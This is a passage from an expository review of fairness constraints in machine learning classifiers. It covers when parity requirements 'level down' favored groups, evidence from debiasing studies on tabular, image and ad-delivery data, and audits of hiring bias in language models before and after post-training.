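Yang and colleagues use this kind of result to work out which groups gain and lose. They study the ideal classifier, the one with the lowest expected cost that any method could reach, so their conclusions don't depend on a particular algorithm or a small sample. Its decision rule under a parity requirement is

$$\text{accept if}\quad \eta(v) > c + \lambda\,\nu(v).$$

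Here $v$ is everything the system may use about a person, $\eta(v)$ is the probability that the person qualifies, and $c$ is the ordinary cutoff. The correction $\nu(v)$ gives the direction and relative size of the adjustment for that person. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the adjustments and is just large enough to bring the gap within the developer's chosen tolerance. If the original system's gap is already within the tolerance, $\lambda$ is zero and nothing changes.

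If the system is allowed to use the group attribute, the correction for demographic parity is $+1/P(A)$ for members of A and $-1/P(B)$ for members of B, where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the groups' shares of the population. When A is favored, $\lambda$ is positive, so A's cutoff rises and B's falls. The corrections for equal opportunity and predictive equality also depend on the person's chance of qualifying, but they have the same signs.

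Parity therefore never lowers the disfavored group's rate or raises the favored group's, where the rate is the one the metric equalizes, such as the true positive rate for equal opportunity. A stricter tolerance can only move the two rates further in these directions. So in this setting, a fall in the favored group's rate doesn't by itself show that the developer did a poor job, because even the best possible classifier under parity would usually lower that rate.

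The formula also moves the smaller group's cutoff further. If A makes up 90% of applicants and B 10%, B's cutoff moves nine times as far as A's, so B's might fall from 0.50 to 0.41 while A's rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. Each decision about a member of B changes B's rate nine times as much as a decision about a member of A changes A's, so closing the gap takes fewer changed decisions in the smaller group. If the smaller group is the favored one, its cutoff rises more than the other group's falls.

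Raising a group's acceptance rate can harm the people it adds. Yang and colleagues prove that enforcing parity cannot raise precision, the share of accepted people who are truly qualified, for the disfavored group or lower it for the favored one. In the worked example, 55 of the 100 people newly accepted from B would be expected to default. Those defaults would harm the borrowers and could make the whole group look riskier to lenders.

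*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar problem in diabetes screening. Screening is worthwhile for patients whose chance of having diabetes is above 1.5%. Equalizing screening rates across racial and ethnic groups would mean lowering that threshold to about 1% for White patients, and those whose risk is between 1% and 1.5% can expect to lose more than they gain from being screened.

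### When the system may not use it

Many systems may not use the group attribute when making decisions. US lenders, for example, may not base credit decisions directly on an applicant's race or gender, a restriction that Yang and colleagues trace to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Two people with identical features must then get the same decision, so the system can only adjust the cutoff for a profile, meaning a combination of features. The correction for demographic parity becomes

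$$\nu(x) = \frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(A)} - \frac{P(B \mid x)}{P(B)},$$

where $P(A \mid x)$ is the share of people with profile $x$ who belong to A. The correction is positive for profiles more typical of A and negative for those more typical of B. If A is favored, applicants who look like members of A face a higher cutoff, and those who look like members of B face a lower one.

But some people with an A-like profile are in B, and some with a B-like profile are in A. Yang and colleagues call these people masked candidates. Because of them, both groups' rates can move in the same direction. The example below again has 1,000 people in each group and an ordinary cutoff of 0.5.

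| Profile | Chance of repaying | Members of A | Members of B | Original decision | Decision under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common in both groups | 0.90 | 200 | 200 | Accept | Accept |
| A-like | 0.55 | 300 | 100 | Accept | Reject |
| B-like | 0.10 | 500 | 700 | Reject | Reject |

The original system accepts 50% of A and 30% of B. Rejecting everyone with the A-like profile equalizes the rates while adding the fewest expected errors, 40. Acceptance rates fall to 20% in both groups, and the 100 masked members of B lose their loans even though the change was meant to help B.

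If the lender could use the group attribute, it would reject only 200 of the A members with that profile, which adds 20 errors and leaves both groups at 30%. This is still leveling down, because B gains nothing. The next people the lender could accept from B have only a 10% chance of repaying, so taking loans away from A adds far fewer errors than giving more loans to B. But B at least keeps its 30%. In this example, hiding group membership from the system leaves both groups worse off once parity is also required.

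Parity can also raise both groups' acceptance rates. Suppose 300 members of B and 100 of A share a profile that scores 0.45, and changing decisions about that profile closes the gap with the least loss. The lender then accepts all 400 to reach parity.

To say exactly when each pattern occurs, Yang and colleagues define

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{\eta(x)-c}{\nu(x)}.$$

The ratio $\zeta$ is a profile's distance from the cutoff divided by how strongly the profile is tied to one group. The decision about that profile flips when $\lambda$ reaches $\zeta$. In the table, $\zeta$ is 0.05 for the A-like profile and 1.2 for the B-like one. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the lender rejects the A-like profile and reaches parity long before it would accept the B-like one.

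Suppose A is the favored group. Neither group's rate rises if every A-like profile has a $\zeta$ no higher than that of any B-like profile, and neither falls if every B-like profile has a lower $\zeta$ than every A-like one. When neither condition holds, the lender may reject some people and accept others, and the effect on each group depends on how many of its members have each profile. A group's rate can fall under a loose tolerance and rise under a strict one.

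Few real systems are likely to meet these conditions. The condition for both rates falling requires that the original system accepted nobody with a B-like profile, and the condition for both rising requires that it accepted everyone with an A-like profile. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so both groups can lose in less extreme cases, whenever enough masked members of B lose their places and too few other members gain them.

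As the features reveal group membership more reliably, masked candidates become rarer and the results approach those of a system that uses the attribute directly. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which a training method arrived at separate cutoffs for each group without ever having access to the attribute. When group labels are missing, the toolkit from Delaney and colleagues uses a second classifier to predict each person's group and then applies that group's cutoff, so anyone placed in the wrong group gets the wrong cutoff.

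### Minimum rate constraints

One way to avoid lowering the favored group's rate is to stop requiring equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, under which the developer makes as few errors as possible while keeping every group's rate above a floor $r$:

$$\text{minimize expected errors subject to}\quad P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s) \ge r \;\text{ for every group } s.$$

The floor can apply to the selection rate, as in the worked example, or to another rate such as recall. In the example, a floor of 40% leads the lender to accept 100 more people from B and leaves A at 50%. With separate cutoffs and no limit on loans, the lender has no reason to reject more people from A, because doing so would add errors without bringing B closer to the floor. A floor of 50% closes the gap, and a higher floor raises both groups' rates.

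Mittelstadt and colleagues tested the idea on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records used to predict who has a high income. The ordinary classifier predicted a high income much less often for women than for men. The researchers varied the cutoff for each sex and kept only the classifiers with the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness.

Enforcing demographic parity steadily lowered the men's selection rate as the gap closed. Raising the minimum selection rate instead increased the women's rate until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. These results come from the training data, because applying the cutoffs to new data added noise. They show that raising the minimum can close the gap without lowering the men's rate, but not how reliably it would do so in practice.

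The accuracy lost by leveling up depends on how much the developer raises the disadvantaged group's rate. Closing the gap this way usually lowers accuracy more than ordinary parity does. In the worked example, it adds 40 errors instead of 20. Because more than three quarters of the people in the Adult data have a negative label, very high minimum rates reduced accuracy considerably. Mittelstadt and colleagues also tried partial leveling up, which gave women the same rate as ordinary parity and left the men's rate alone. This was more accurate than ordinary parity, although a gap remained. The last row of the worked example shows why it was more accurate. Accepting 100 people from B adds 10 errors, and partial leveling up avoids the 10 more that ordinary parity adds by rejecting 100 people from A.

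The toolkit by Delaney and colleagues makes such floors easy to use. For example, a developer can ask for the most accurate classifier whose recall is at least 70% in every group. If no set of cutoffs meets that floor, the toolkit returns the closest one it can find.

Someone still has to choose the minimum standard for each group, and some gaps are hard to close by raising the worse-off group's results. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resource-constrained Fairness* that if a model ranks a group's members badly enough, raising that group's recall to match another group's could mean selecting all of its members. It may be impossible to equalize precision by leveling up.

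A different safeguard keeps the equality requirement but adds a minimum performance level for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests basing this minimum on how the group would do without any fairness requirement, which makes leveling down impossible. In the worked example, this safeguard leaves the lender with the 40-error option.

Requiring only that the total not fall is a weaker safeguard. For ad delivery, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* cites simulations in which fairness interventions risked leveling down unless they were barred from reducing the total number of ad impressions. A similar rule for loans would prevent a lender from accepting 300 applicants from each group but would still allow it to accept 400 from each.

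### Fairness terms that reward the gap or the worst-off group

Developers often add a fairness term to the quantity they minimize instead of setting a hard constraint. The weight on the term determines how much accuracy or profit they will give up. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* compares two such terms in a lending model with separate cutoffs. Let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be the groups' rejection rates, with B's higher. The egalitarian term is the gap,

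$$|U_A-U_B| = U_B-U_A,$$

while the Rawlsian term is the higher rejection rate,

$$\max(U_A,U_B) = U_B.$$

Rejecting more people from A raises $U_A$, which shrinks the gap but leaves the Rawlsian term unchanged. The paper proves that more weight on the Rawlsian term never raises either group's cutoff, whereas more weight on the egalitarian term never raises B's cutoff or lowers A's.

In a simulation based on US credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, both the Rawlsian and egalitarian terms lowered the cutoff for Black applicants. The Rawlsian term left the cutoff for white applicants near 600, but the egalitarian term had raised it to 700 once the fairness weight reached about 0.4.

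The choice of fairness term also affected the lender's results after borrowers' scores had changed. The simulation raised an applicant's score by 75 points for repayment and lowered it by 150 for a default and 50 for a rejection. With the Rawlsian term, the lender did better by lowering the cutoff for Black applicants from about 655 to 580, because some of the new borrowers repaid and became better risks. With the egalitarian term, the lender's losses on white applicants, who made up 88% of the data, outweighed that gain.

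### Whether the favored group's loss is necessary

Mittelstadt and colleagues call the harm to the favored group unnecessary because it doesn't cause the other group's gain. The worked example supports this claim if the lender can make more loans. Accepting 100 more people from B raises the total from 800 to 900 and helps B as much as the transfer does. Also rejecting 100 people from A doesn't help B, and it doubles the number of extra errors.

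Now suppose the lender has money for only 800 loans. It can't accept another 100 people from B without rejecting 100 from A, so A's loss is necessary for B's gain. The lender ends up accepting 400 people from each group. Maximizing accuracy with no limit on loans gives the same outcome, so the rates alone can't show whether A's loss was necessary.

Mittelstadt and Russell, two of the researchers who made the original claim, accept in their later paper with Goethals and Delaney that limited resources can make such a loss necessary. Goethals and colleagues still reject harming the favored group solely to achieve equality when resources are unlimited. But they note that universities, hospitals and employers often have a fixed number of places, and that even a bank can lend only a limited amount in a given period.

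They also prove that when the number of places is fixed, the most ambitious form of leveling up, helping the worst-off group as much as possible, leads to parity. This holds at least for harms that fall as a group gets more places. Giving any empty places to the worst-off group helps it. If the places are full and another group is better off, moving some of that group's places to the worst-off group helps too. The process stops only when the groups are equal.

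This doesn't excuse every loss under a limit. If the lender takes 100 loans from A and gives only 60 to B, the other 40 go unused, and A's loss of them helps nobody. Goethals and colleagues say that deliberately leaving resources unused like this would be leveling down. Whether B's gain justifies the other 60 losses is a moral question.

Some limits are assumptions rather than physical facts. In the Broward County analysis, Corbett-Davies and colleagues fixed detentions at 30% to match the share of defendants whom COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. Unlike university places, releases are not limited in number. The county could close the gap by lowering the detention rate for Black defendants to the white rate of 18%, without detaining any more white defendants. By the researchers' reasoning, this would allow more violent crime, so the harm would fall on the public instead of on white defendants.

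Even when a transfer is necessary, some of the people who gain places are less likely to benefit or succeed than those who lose them. Goethals and colleagues measured this effect on six datasets as the fall in precision, holding the number of people selected constant. Averaged over all selection rates from 1% to 100%, demographic parity lowered precision by 2.5 percentage points on the Adult data, 6.9 on a dataset of celebrity faces and 0.1 on a dataset of skin conditions. Equal opportunity usually lowered it less, for example by 0.9 points on the Adult data. Within a single dataset, however, the fall could be negligible at one selection rate and large at another.

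In theory, the loss can be much larger. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) shows that for some fairness definitions, the loss has no upper bound compared with choosing the people expected to benefit most. It also proposes two definitions with a bounded loss, one of them a variant of equal opportunity.

A limit on places can also undo parity that a developer has already achieved. Goethals and colleagues applied several standard debiasing methods to the Adult data, then moved the cutoff to select more or fewer people. The gap in selection rates varied widely with the cutoff. If a hospital changes a model's default cutoff to fit its budget, the gap may be very different from the one measured in an evaluation at the default.

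## How often debiasing classifiers makes a group worse off

In theory, enforcing parity usually makes the favored group worse off. Only a few studies report each group's results before and after debiasing, which are needed to measure how much the favored group loses in practice and whether the other group gains anything.

### Early evidence from image classifiers and toolkits

Dominik Zietlow and colleagues gave the first prominent warning in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), which examined published methods for making image classifiers fairer. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, most of the methods narrowed the gap in recall across a range of tasks by lowering average recall for every group, and the favored group lost the most. This is leveling down in the strict sense, in the form that hurts both groups.

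A likely reason is that none of the published methods measured error rates on held-out images, even though large image models almost memorize their training images. Mittelstadt and colleagues suspect that the models simply got worse overall and that the gap shrank as a side effect.

Mittelstadt and colleagues then ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits. For Fairlearn, they took the quick-start example, which trains a decision tree to predict income from the Adult census data, and allowed a deeper tree so the model could treat the groups differently. They enforced parity in selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates (the share of low earners the model correctly identifies), one at a time. Each time, the favored group's rate fell and the other group's rose. Men were favored on the first two rates and women on the third.

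A run with IBM's AI Fairness 360 that gave some training examples more weight than others had the same result. Some of the toolkit's other code samples didn't improve fairness even on their own training data.

Mittelstadt and colleagues call these runs leveling down, in their broader sense of the term. In the strict sense, all four are transfers, because the disfavored group gained each time. The runs show that ordinary use of the toolkits lowers the favored group's rate, but four runs of sample code can't show how often this happens.

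### Mostly transfers in tabular data

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. They used five standard fairness datasets of 1,000 to 45,222 people, covering income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. Each of the 32 tasks combined a dataset with sex, race or age and one of four types of model. The researchers ran eight debiasing methods on each task 20 times, splitting the data at random into training and test sets, and compared each group's rates with those of the original model.

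The table shows how many of the 32 tasks had a statistically significant change in selection rate.

| Method | How it works | Favored group's rate fell | Other group's rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains the model to rely less on group membership | 14 | 16 |
| Reweighting | Gives underrepresented groups more weight in training | 22 | 21 |
| Equalized odds processing | Adjusts predictions to equalize error rates | 17 | 22 |
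| Fair-SMOTE | Rebalances the training data and removes biased labels | 20 | 24 |
| LTDD | Removes the biased parts of features | 15 | 17 |
| MAAT | Combines a model built for accuracy with one built for fairness | 19 | 21 |
| FairMask | Replaces people's group labels with predicted ones | 11 | 15 |
| MirrorFair | Combines models trained on the original data and an altered copy | 15 | 28 |

Across all 256 combinations of method and task, the favored group's selection rate fell in 52.0% and rose in 7.4%. The other group's rate rose in 64.1% and fell in 3.1%. True positive rates followed a similar pattern. The methods that narrowed the gaps most also tended to lower the favored group's rates more and raise the other group's rates more.

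Depending on the method, the favored group's selection rate fell with a large effect in 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks, and the other group's rose with a large effect in 37.5% to 84.4%. "Large" here is based on Cliff's delta, which measures how consistently one set of runs comes out above another, so a small change can count as large if it happens in nearly every run. The favored group's average loss was only 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points, from a starting rate of 48.9%. Some tasks had much larger losses. In one, Fair-SMOTE cut the favored group's true positive rate from 53.9% to 18.2%.

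Chen and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum, meaning that one group gains while the other loses, but the gains and losses aren't always equal. Adversarial debiasing lowered the favored group's selection rate by 2.6 points on average and raised the other group's by 0.6. Fair-SMOTE lowered the favored group's rate by the same amount but raised the other group's by 4.9 points.

The study reports each group's changes separately, so it doesn't directly show how often one group lost while the other gained, but the counts put bounds on it. Reweighting lowered the favored group's rate in 22 of 32 tasks and raised the other group's in 21, so both must have happened in at least 11 tasks. The same calculation across all methods gives at least 49 such transfers among the 256 combinations. In at least 32 others, the disfavored group gained without a significant loss for the favored one. Leveling down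 is possible only in the 92 combinations where the disfavored group's rate did not significantly rise, and both groups' rates could have fallen together in at most 8.

So Chen and colleagues are right that tabular data doesn't show the pattern that Zietlow and colleagues found in images. They think the methods may generalize better on tabular data. Their debiased models made errors on 9% of the training data on average, so the models had not memorized it, and the changes on the training data resembled those on the test data.

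In 60.9% of combinations, the disfavored group's false positive rate rose, meaning that a larger share of its unqualified members received favorable decisions. Chen and colleagues count this as a benefit because the decision is favorable, but a loan may be of little benefit to someone who can't afford to repay it.

The pattern also held for groups defined by two attributes, such as race and sex. Chen and colleagues tested seven of the methods on 12 such tasks, each with four groups. The most favored group's selection rate fell in 48.8% of the combinations of method and task, and the least favored group's rose in 67.9%. The second most favored group gained about as often as it lost, with 23 gains and 25 losses. Maheshwari and colleagues had earlier found that, in images and text, methods hurt the best-off combined group without helping the worst-off one.

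### Debiasing only the disfavored group

If the favored group's loss doesn't cause the other group's gain, a developer could keep the original decisions for the favored group and debias only those for the other group. Chen and colleagues tried this with MirrorFair, the method that most often helped the disfavored group, and compared this one-sided version with ordinary MirrorFair on the same 32 tasks.

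The disfavored group did equally well under both versions in 31 tasks. The favored group's selection rate was higher under the one-sided version in 19 tasks and lower in one. Accuracy was higher under the one-sided version in two tasks, lower in two and tied in 28. Relative to the original models, one-sided debiasing raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for ordinary MirrorFair. A lender using the one-sided version would therefore need to fund about one more loan per 100 applicants than with ordinary MirrorFair.

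Yet the ordinary version scored better on the gap metrics. The one-sided version had a larger gap in selection rates in 16 tasks and a smaller gap in one. Anyone choosing by the gap would pick the version that makes the favored group worse off, even though the other group gains nothing extra.

One-sided debiasing levels up, but it often leaves part of the gap. Chen and colleagues also tried to close the gap completely by lowering the disfavored group's cutoff until its selection rate matched the favored group's. This was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of 32 tasks. Both approaches need to know each person's group when making the decision, and many lenders may not use that information.

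### Images, where both groups often lose accuracy

Tan and colleagues tested 13 methods for training image classifiers against their no-harm condition, which requires that no group do worse than under the original model. Some of the methods were designed for fairness and others were general training techniques. The seven datasets contained faces, photographs of people, skin conditions and birds. In the bird dataset, the groups are backgrounds of land and water, so it tests whether classifiers rely on misleading patterns, not how they treat people.

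Tan and colleagues measured harm as a fall in a group's accuracy or, for medical images, in its AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. They were unusually careful to tune the ordinary baseline models as thoroughly as the debiased ones, using more than 10,000 hours of computing on high-end chips in total.

One method could not handle one dataset, which left 90 results on test data:

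- In 29 (32%), both groups did better than under the baseline.
- In 9 (10%), the disadvantaged group gained and the advantaged group lost.
- In 39 (43%), both groups did worse.
- In 13 (14%), the advantaged group gained and the disadvantaged group lost.

RandAugment was the only method that improved results for both groups on all seven datasets. It makes random changes to the training images so that the model learns from more varied examples, and is not a fairness method. FSCL, which trains a model to represent images with the same label similarly whatever the person's group, improved results for both groups on four datasets. GapReg, which directly penalizes the gap between groups, and FIS, which changes how training data is sampled, did so on none.

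Tan and colleagues describe RandAugment as consistently improving parity, but this depends on the metric. Its demographic parity score improved on five of the seven datasets, but it narrowed the accuracy gap on only two and widened it slightly on the other five. Where the accuracy gap widened, both groups still gained accuracy, but the group that was already ahead gained more.

Not all of the 39 results in which both groups lost are leveling down either, because the gap didn't always shrink. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the models had to recognize wavy hair in men and women. Ten of the 13 methods lowered accuracy for both sexes, but only two of those ten narrowed the gap between them.

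A model's parity score can rise even when debiasing makes a group worse off. MCDP, a method that enforces demographic parity, raised the CelebA model's parity score from 67 to 93 out of 100. But accuracy for the worse-served sex fell from 83.8% to 77.1%, and the accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 6.8 to 7.5 points.

The counts are rough, because many differences were a fraction of a percentage point and Tan and colleagues allowed no margin for chance. When they also sorted the results using validation data, a separate set of images for choosing between models, only 49 of the 90 cases were sorted the same way. RandAugment's were sorted the same way on all seven datasets, which makes its result more convincing than the others.

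### Vision-language models

Tan and colleagues also tested models that handle both images and text, without training them for the task, including CLIP, which matches images to captions, and versions of CLIP debiased with two methods, SFID and FairerCLIP. The original CLIP recognized wavy hair with 83.4% accuracy for the better-served sex and 67.4% for the other. SFID reduced these figures to about 80.1% and 66.4%. This was leveling down, because the gap narrowed from 16.0 to 13.7 points while accuracy fell for both sexes. SFID also leveled down on the bird images. FairerCLIP changed CLIP's results much less.

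Larger models that answer questions about images had a related problem. On the wavy-hair task, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an accuracy gap of 4.7 points between the sexes, compared with 6.8 for the ordinary classifier trained on the task. But Qwen was right only 66.0% of the time for the worse-served sex, compared with 83.8% for the classifier. This was not leveling down, because nobody had debiased Qwen, but choosing by the gap alone would still have meant picking the model that was less accurate for both sexes.

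Making a model larger didn't reliably narrow the gap. From the smallest to the largest version of LLaVA-1.6, average accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.8%, while the average gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

### Meeting a parity rule by showing fewer ads

An advertising platform can easily equalize who sees a job ad by showing it to fewer people. *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) simulated a platform that decides whether to show each user a job ad or something else, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women in each run, and repeated every run 30 times.

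In the key scenario, men and women had the same average chance of clicking on the job ad, about 4.8%. The platform earned 0.2 for each click. Showing a man something else was worth 0.03, so the platform did best by showing the job ad to men whose chance of clicking was above 0.03/0.2, or 15%. Other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach women, which raised the value of showing women something else. Once that value reached 0.2, the platform had no reason to show women the job ad, because even a woman certain to click would earn it no more than showing her something else.

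A parity rule requires equal shares of men and women to see the job ad. Showing it to more women loses money, so the platform does better by showing it to fewer men. When the value of showing women something else reached about 0.35, the most profitable way to obey the rule was to show the job ad to nobody, which left men worse off without helping women.

Baumann and colleagues then required the platform to show the job ad as many times as it would have without the parity rule. Women saw more of the ads and men saw fewer, so the rule produced a transfer instead of leveling down. The platform bore the extra cost in lost revenue, though in practice a platform could try to pass that cost on to advertisers unless regulators stopped it.

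The simulation shows what a profit-maximizing platform would do at certain prices, not how often those prices occur. Leveling down appeared only in the scenarios with strong competition for women's attention. But Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) warns that Meta could meet the compliance metrics in its settlement with the US Justice Department by leveling down. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* points out two more weaknesses in the settlement, which counts how many times people see an ad instead of how many different people see it and allows Meta to apply the correction only to small advertisers.

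### Corrections sent to the wrong group

Debiasing can also fail because the method misidentifies the group that needs help. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that predict which college students will finish their programs, so that advisers can contact the others. Colleges usually buy these systems and cannot change the model. The researchers therefore built their own model from 168,550 student records at a college in Ontario, Canada, and tested six methods that adjust a model's predictions without changing the model itself. They could not check how closely their model matched the college's.

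Two of the six methods, as the researchers implemented them, assumed that the smallest group was disadvantaged. At this college, international students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. Both methods widened the gap. The table shows their results and those of two methods that narrowed a gap. "Missed" students are those the model wrongly predicted would succeed, so no adviser contacted them.

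| Method | Group | Predicted to succeed | Unsuccessful students missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option | Domestic | 75.6% → 71.3% | 43.8% → 38.4% |
| | International | 91.6% → 92.1% | 56.3% → 58.2% |
| Bias mitigation | Domestic | 75.6% → 75.6% | 43.8% → 43.8% |
| | International | 91.6% → 95.6% | 56.3% → 77.3% |
| Conformal prediction | Domestic | 75.6% → 47.0% | 43.8% → 16.4% |
| | International | 91.6% → 43.6% | 56.3% → 8.7% |
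| Bias scores | Men | 77.0% → 91.4% | 40.6% → 73.4% |
| | Women | 87.8% → 96.3% | 56.1% → 83.7% |

The bias mitigation method changed 706 predictions, all for international students. Rerunning it with 20 random seeds gave the same result each time. McConvey and colleagues then set both methods to treat the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged. The reject option method now narrowed the gap from about 16 points to 8.6, though it missed more domestic students who were struggling. The bias mitigation method changed nothing, because the researchers' version could correct only a numerical minority.

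These results are hard to classify because a prediction of success is not clearly a benefit. It saves a student who is doing well from an unnecessary meeting, but it hides a struggling student from advisers. The bias mitigation that seemed to help international students left many more of the struggling ones without support.

The bias scores method nearly eliminated the gap in true positive rates between men and women by raising both rates above 99%, so it leveled up by that metric. But it did this by predicting success for almost everyone. Both men and women would have less access to support, because advisers would miss 73% of the men and 84% of the women who needed help.

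Conformal prediction had the opposite effect. It sharply lowered both groups' predicted success rates, which McConvey and colleagues describe as equalizing harm. But it also missed far fewer struggling students in both groups, so with enough advisers it might have been leveling up. It flagged about half of all students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, that would mean 100 students per adviser. McConvey and colleagues estimate that colleges can usually contact only 8% to 25% of students.

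### How common leveling down is

The next table sorts the results that researchers reported in enough detail to count. When some groups lose and none gain, the result is leveling down only if the gap between groups also narrowed, and the larger studies don't always show that it did.

| Evidence | What the researchers measured | A group loses, none gains | Disfavored group gains, favored group loses | A group gains, none loses |
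|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit runs by Mittelstadt and colleagues | Selection, true positive or true negative rate | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Tabular data, Chen and colleagues | Selection rate | At most 92 of 256 | At least 49 of 256 | At least 32 of 256 |
| Images, Tan and colleagues | Accuracy or AUC | 39 of 90 | 9 of 90 | 29 of 90 |

These results support the claim that the favored group often does worse after debiasing, but they don't show that strict leveling down is the usual outcome. In tabular data, which lenders and employers mostly use, the disfavored group usually gained. In image data, it was common for both groups to do worse, but often the gap between them didn't narrow when they did.

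The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. In the earlier lending example, closing the gap with the fewest errors meant accepting 100 more people from the disfavored group and 100 fewer from the favored one. Chen and colleagues, who looked at selection rates, would record a gain for the disfavored group and a loss for the favored one. But the change also adds about 10 errors in each group, so Tan and colleagues would record harm to both because accuracy falls.

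The choice of measure can't fully explain why results differ between studies, because Zietlow and colleagues found that recall fell for every group in image data, while Chen and colleagues found that it usually rose for the disfavored group in tabular data. The type of data, or how well the methods generalize from it, probably matters too. Nearly all of this evidence comes from benchmark datasets and simulations. Banks that debias their lending models rarely publish each group's approval rate before and after, so people outside the bank usually can't tell whether debiasing made any group worse off.

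## Language models that favor some groups, and what debiasing removes

Language models that screen job applicants often favor women and Black candidates. Removing this bias therefore takes an advantage from historically disadvantaged groups. It leads to more interviews for other applicants with some models but not with others.

### What the hiring audits found

Wang and colleagues tested 29 models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. The 20 instruction-tuned models, those that had been through post-training, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. All 20 favored women, and 18 favored Black candidates.

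These percentages make the gaps sound larger than they are, because the model had to pick one of two candidates each time. Given a man and a woman with equal qualifications, it would pick the woman about 53 times out of 100 and the man 47 times, and 53 is 13% more than 47. The split is about 52 to 48 in favor of Black candidates and about 52 to 48 against disabled candidates.

In past experiments, human employers gave women 4% more positive responses than men, and disabled applicants 41% fewer than others. So the models seem to favor women more than employers do and to penalize disability much less. The comparison is rough, since an employer could respond to both applicants or to neither.

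In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had language models screen job candidates. For each of about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs, they created four pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

The oldest of the 14 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points economists had found in a field experiment with large US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names. Seven clearly favored Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Two more favored Black names by about 0.4 points, which is weak evidence given the number of models tested. The other four had no significant gap.

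The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favored women, by up to 5.80 points. The largest gap was for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which answered yes for only about a quarter of candidates. At that rate, a 5.80-point gap means that roughly 28% of women and 22% of men got a yes. The ratio between them is about 0.79, which would narrowly fail the four-fifths rule.

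Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models dates from 2023. OpenAI had also post-trained that model, so post-training doesn't always lead to favoring Black candidates or women. The effect presumably depends on what developers train the model to do.

A model with no overall gap between groups can still give different answers when only the name changes. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 11.7% of the Black-White pairs, but the answers favored the White name in 1,382 of those pairs and the Black name in 1,421, so the differences almost cancelled out. Some of these differences may be due to the particular names rather than race.

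### Models before and after post-training

To find out where the favoritism comes from, Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of models. Each pair had the same architecture, but one was instruction-tuned and the other was a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no post-training. Both were given the same hiring decisions to make. The researchers report that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

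The increases are so large partly because the base models showed hardly any preference. They also gave little weight to qualifications, and their choices were close to random. Post-training increased the weight on every qualification too, by 235% to 352%. In this kind of regression, all the weights grow when choices become less random, even if the relative importance of each factor stays the same.

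The table below therefore compares the effect of group membership with that of a year of education, using the published regression results.

| Candidate, against an otherwise identical one | Chance of selection, base models | Chance of selection, after post-training | Equivalent in years of education, base models | Equivalent in years of education, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 50.6% | 53.2% | +1.2 | +1.3 |
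| Black against White | 50.5% | 52.4% | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled against non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Measured against education, the advantages for women and Black candidates hardly changed. Measured against other qualifications, such as grades or work experience, they increased somewhat more, but by no more than about 53%. The penalty for disabled candidates shrank relative to every qualification used for comparison.

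The matched pairs are good evidence that post-training makes race, gender and disability affect more decisions, which is what matters to an applicant, but much weaker evidence that it creates a new preference. Much of the change may come from the model learning to do the task at all, which strengthens any preferences it already had. The pairs also can't show which part of post-training is responsible, since they compare models before and after the whole process.

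Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in a different task. In *Bias after Prompting*, they studied sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, for example in occupations stereotyped by gender. For Mistral and Falcon models, the pattern of gender bias across occupations was almost the same before and after instruction tuning (correlation above 0.98). However, the biases became somewhat weaker, and a model that links "she" with nursing does not necessarily prefer to hire women.

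The size of the advantage depends on the candidate's qualifications. When a résumé in the matched pairs listed no work experience, the advantage for women and Black candidates was only about half as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates roughly doubled. Post-training also increased the reward for strong general skills more for all three groups than for other candidates. A developer therefore couldn't remove the advantage by subtracting the same amount from every woman's score.

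Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation of the disability penalty in the training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their study whose data is fully open. They used a language model to sort 110,295 safety-related examples. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, slightly less often than gender (5.8%) or race (5.1%). Examples with arguments for a group's equality were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race.

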